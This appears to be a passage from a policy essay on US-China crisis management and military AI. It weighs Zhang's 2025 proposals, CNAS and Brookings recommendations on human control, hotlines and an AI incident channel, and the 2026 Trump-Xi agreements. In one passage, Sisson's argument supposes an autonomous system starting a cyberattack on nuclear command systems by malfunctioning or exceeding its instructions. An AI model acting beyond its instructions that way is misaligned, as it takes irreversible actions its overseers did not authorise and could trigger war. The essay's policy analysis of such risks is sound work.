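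Zhang's warning about AI emergencies applies to the drone collision itself, and his older work on misjudgement and closed channels applies to the response. He does not discuss the steps in between, when officers try to learn whether anyone ordered the collision and software influences what they believe. AI changes the case most at those steps, which Xiao, Qi, Sun and the Americans describe.

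## Zhang's remedies and the American answers

Zhang published his fullest set of remedies in December 2025, soon after Trump and Xi met in South Korea and relations began to steady. He intended them for crises over Taiwan, the South China Sea and Korea, and did not mention AI. Some of them would still help after an accident like the drone collision. American analysts and some Chinese analysts have proposed other measures specifically for military AI.

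### The proposals of December 2025

Zhang concedes that high-level hotlines have not worked well in crises. He wants the presidents, defence departments and foreign ministries to use them more often and arrange calls faster, so that each side can share information and explain its intentions. He also asked the presidents to exchange visits in 2026, and the foreign and defence ministers to resume regular contact.

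Below that level, he would keep the maritime consultations and the defence policy talks and concentrate on four more dialogues. The two militaries' joint staffs would hold one. Diplomats and defence officials would together attend the other three, on Asia-Pacific security, on arms control and non-proliferation, and on strategic stability.

Zhang's confidence-building measures begin with better rules for encounters at sea and in the air and better notice of major military activities. He would add advance notice of ballistic missile launches, a joint statement on nuclear failsafe, and an agreement that neither country will use nuclear weapons first. He also suggests two pledges to keep other countries from drawing China and the United States into a war. China would reaffirm that it will never use force in disputes with its neighbours, and the United States would declare its alliances purely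 defensive.

### Which of them would help after an AI incident

The hotline is the most obviously useful remedy. After the drone collision, a Chinese official could call to say that nobody had ordered it. But the official might not know that yet, and Zhang does not discuss what to say in the meantime. In the essays that Xiao and colleagues published in June, Qi Haotian suggests a short template for this, covering when the fault occurred, which systems it affected, how sure officials are of the cause, any signs of faked data, and what they have done to contain the fault.

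A faster line of communication won't help if officials don't have permission to use it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that Chinese officials avoid talking to their American counterparts until the top leaders have decided on a response. That can take days. Zhang's shorter lead times would therefore require Chinese leaders to authorise someone in advance to share basic facts.

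Rules for encounters could prevent the collision. The two militaries could agree how far apart drones must stay and what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator. Zhang asks for better rules but doesn't mention unmanned craft. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ask in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) what happens when one country's autonomous drone ship hits another's. Zhang's joint staff dialogue would be a sensible place to work out an answer.

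Advance notice of missile launches could help officers catch errors by AI warning software, though it would not help with the drones. If the software classified a Chinese missile test as an attack, an American officer who already knew about the test would have a reason to doubt the warning. A failsafe statement could also cover AI in nuclear command systems, if the two governments chose to include it.

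A no-first-use agreement is meant to keep leaders from deliberately starting a nuclear war, so it would not prevent a malfunction or help explain one. Qi still thinks no-first-use commitments would add stability if AI made a weaker power's nuclear forces easier to find. The commitments could help only if the weaker power believed them.

### Proposals made for military AI

Stokes had set out a wider agenda with Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene in CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023). They describe five ways military AI could raise the risk of war: it could give China a military edge, affect decisions and information, and be used in uncrewed systems, in surveillance, and in command and communications.

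Three of their nine recommendations are close to his own. They want the United States to negotiate confidence-building measures on military AI with China, to keep working on general crisis channels despite the setbacks, and to make military AI a central part of diplomacy on nuclear weapons. Zhang proposed something like the last of these in January 2024. However, their first two recommendations are to place narrow limits on China's progress in military AI and to keep American forces at the cutting edge.

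In 2026 Stokes and Remler suggested that experts from both governments work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires in practice. They also wanted AI talks to cover conventional weapons, so that each side could better tell an accident from an intended attack. Sun Chenghao of CISS is more cautious, and in the June essays he advises the governments to build on principles they already share before starting substantive military talks or technical cooperation.

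Melanie Sisson wrote the American part of Brookings' September 2026 exchange, *Advancing human control of military AI*, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the other. According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might otherwise start one by malfunctioning or exceeding its instructions.

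Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, a version of Zhang's hotline. In his example, defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has understood what happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

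### Agreeing on human control, and on what it means

Chinese and American officials both endorse human control in general terms. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said in March that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons was ambiguous enough to let it build them later. Neither country joined the declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

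Jiang warns that the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) points out that Chinese experts had begun to define the phrase, but that American experts did not use it.

Much of the work on definitions takes place in the Track II dialogue between CISS and Brookings. Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, and John Allen, a retired American officer, started the project in 2019. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations were at their worst, holding in-person meetings in third countries. The teams also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments.

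Because there were few real cases to study, the experts discussed hypothetical ones involving autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. The two sides agreed on 25 terms but still disagreed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) consists of parallel glossaries, one by each team. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Parallel definitions at least let negotiators see where the two sides define the same word differently.

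Zhang also values unofficial talks. In January 2024 he wanted scholars to agree on the format and content of a nuclear dialogue before officials began one. He sits on CISS's academic committee, but that does not mean he took part in the dialogue between CISS and Brookings.

### Guardrails as an "insurance policy"

American officials use "guardrails" to mean agreed limits and communication channels that keep competition from becoming conflict. Zhang reported in August 2024 that China had great doubts about them, fearing that they would serve as an "insurance policy" and free the United States to apply more pressure. The reasoning resembles a common worry that people take more risks once they are insured. If American leaders trust a hotline to contain any clash, they may send more ships and aircraft towards China.

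The 2023 CNAS agenda combines confidence-building measures with efforts to hold back China's military AI, which gives this fear some basis. But the same fear would also be a reason to oppose the hotlines Zhang recommends. He presents the fear as a Chinese concern, and in the same article he calls for the two countries to establish and maintain the necessary channels.

Stokes and Remler respond to American critics who say that diplomacy encourages the United States to accommodate China and that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler accept that China's poor record on earlier commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal, calls for vigilance. Still, they think talks can strengthen deterrence, because the United States can use them to tell Chinese leaders how it would respond to particular actions.

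Zhang also reports a Chinese objection to where American forces operate. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other around the world, whereas all the friction between Chinese and American forces has occurred near China. In this view, the only way to avoid a crisis is for the United States to reduce or stop military activities there that China sees as a threat. Zhang left this demand out of his December 2025 proposals and asked for better rules for military encounters, which would matter most if the encounters continued.

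Senior American officials cited by Bresnick see the same encounters differently. They believe that China uses risky manoeuvres to force changes in lawful American operations. If they are right, withdrawing would reward the behaviour that causes the danger. Bresnick also argues that Chinese military theory treats crises as opportunities, citing official PLA guidance from 2013 that describes measured escalation as useful for political goals. But Chinese views on controlling a war have become more cautious in the past few years, so a 2013 text is weak evidence of what commanders would do now.

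Fewer patrols would mean fewer chances for a collision, whoever was at fault. The dispute is over what the United States would give up in return. That also makes Zhang's rule of putting prevention first harder to accept than it sounds. He applies it mainly to American conduct, such as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, while many Americans would apply it to Chinese pilots. Testing a drone's software properly before sending it to sea is also prevention, and neither government would have to change its position on Taiwan to do it.

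### Arms talks and mutual vulnerability

James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, argues in *Dealing With a China That Will Not Talk* (2024) that China has made clear it has "no interest" in discussing arms limitations. He also criticises the United States for giving little thought to what it would offer in return.

Zhang's account partly supports him. Zhang writes that China will join nuclear disarmament only after deep American and Russian cuts. He also says China ended nuclear talks after a first meeting in 2008 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. His August 2024 article reports that arms control consultations stopped that year for the same reason. But he says the United States has turned down talks too. In 2019 the Trump administration demanded that China join its nuclear negotiations with Russia. The Chinese government said it would consider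 a bilateral dialogue on strategic security and arms control, but received no positive response.

Acton's argument about limits on weapons is well supported, but it is weaker if his title means that China refuses all discussion. Zhang wants a strategic stability dialogue based on mutual vulnerability, without cuts to China's arsenal.

The United States finds mutual vulnerability difficult to accept because it plans "counterforce" strikes, which are strikes on an opponent's nuclear weapons to limit the damage it could do. Acton explains that this gives American planners a reason to want more weapons whenever China builds more. He wants the president to order a realistic assessment of whether such strikes could work. He argues that an arms race would be futile if China could always retaliate with devastating force. Acton doesn't expect talks soon, but his reasoning leads towards the mutual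 vulnerability that Zhang wants both governments to acknowledge.

### How much to borrow from the Cold War

In April 2023 Zhang argued that China and the United States could learn from the Cold War standoff, when Washington and Moscow built mechanisms that avoided war. In August 2024 he warned against "simply copying" the American-Soviet model. These positions are compatible because he keeps Cold War tools such as hotlines in his later proposals but rejects the idea that stability requires two huge and roughly equal nuclear arsenals.

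In the June collection, Dong Ting of CISS argues for preserving time to decide in a crisis, using the hotline between Washington and Moscow as her example. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a critical message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy and be decoded. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June and first formally used it during the 1967 Middle East war. In Dong's view, the hotline settled no fundamental dispute but sometimes gave leaders a few more hours before an irreversible decision. She wants a similar delay when a fake video spreads during a crisis, so that officials can check it before their governments respond.

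### What the governments have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes that agreement but thinks it draws attention away from a harder problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) notes that the agreement is nonbinding and warns that AI in intelligence and planning systems could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A president could make the final decision personally and still rely on a mistaken assessment by software. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

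The AI talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue. By then, according to Stokes and Remler, military talks had also revived. In September American officials proposed a system for reporting AI-related national security incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed it with Vice Premier He Lifeng before Xi visited the White House later that month, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The presidents agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) that the Chinese government had confirmed both.

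Lonergan regards these steps as confidence-building measures, since they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Even so, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two years earlier, Zhang had reported that China distrusted guardrails because they might help the United States.

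The channel resembles the hotline Jiang had proposed earlier that month, but he wanted a military one. Bessent and He are economic officials, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI talks held during trade consultations. Unless the two militaries can use the channel, it may do little to help officers trying to understand a drone collision.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, so Zhang got the presidential visits he had asked for. Disputes over AI chips remained, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

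This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as ruling out autonomy "for major military actions". A routine surveillance flight is hardly a major military action, so the two drones over the South China Sea could probably still steer themselves.
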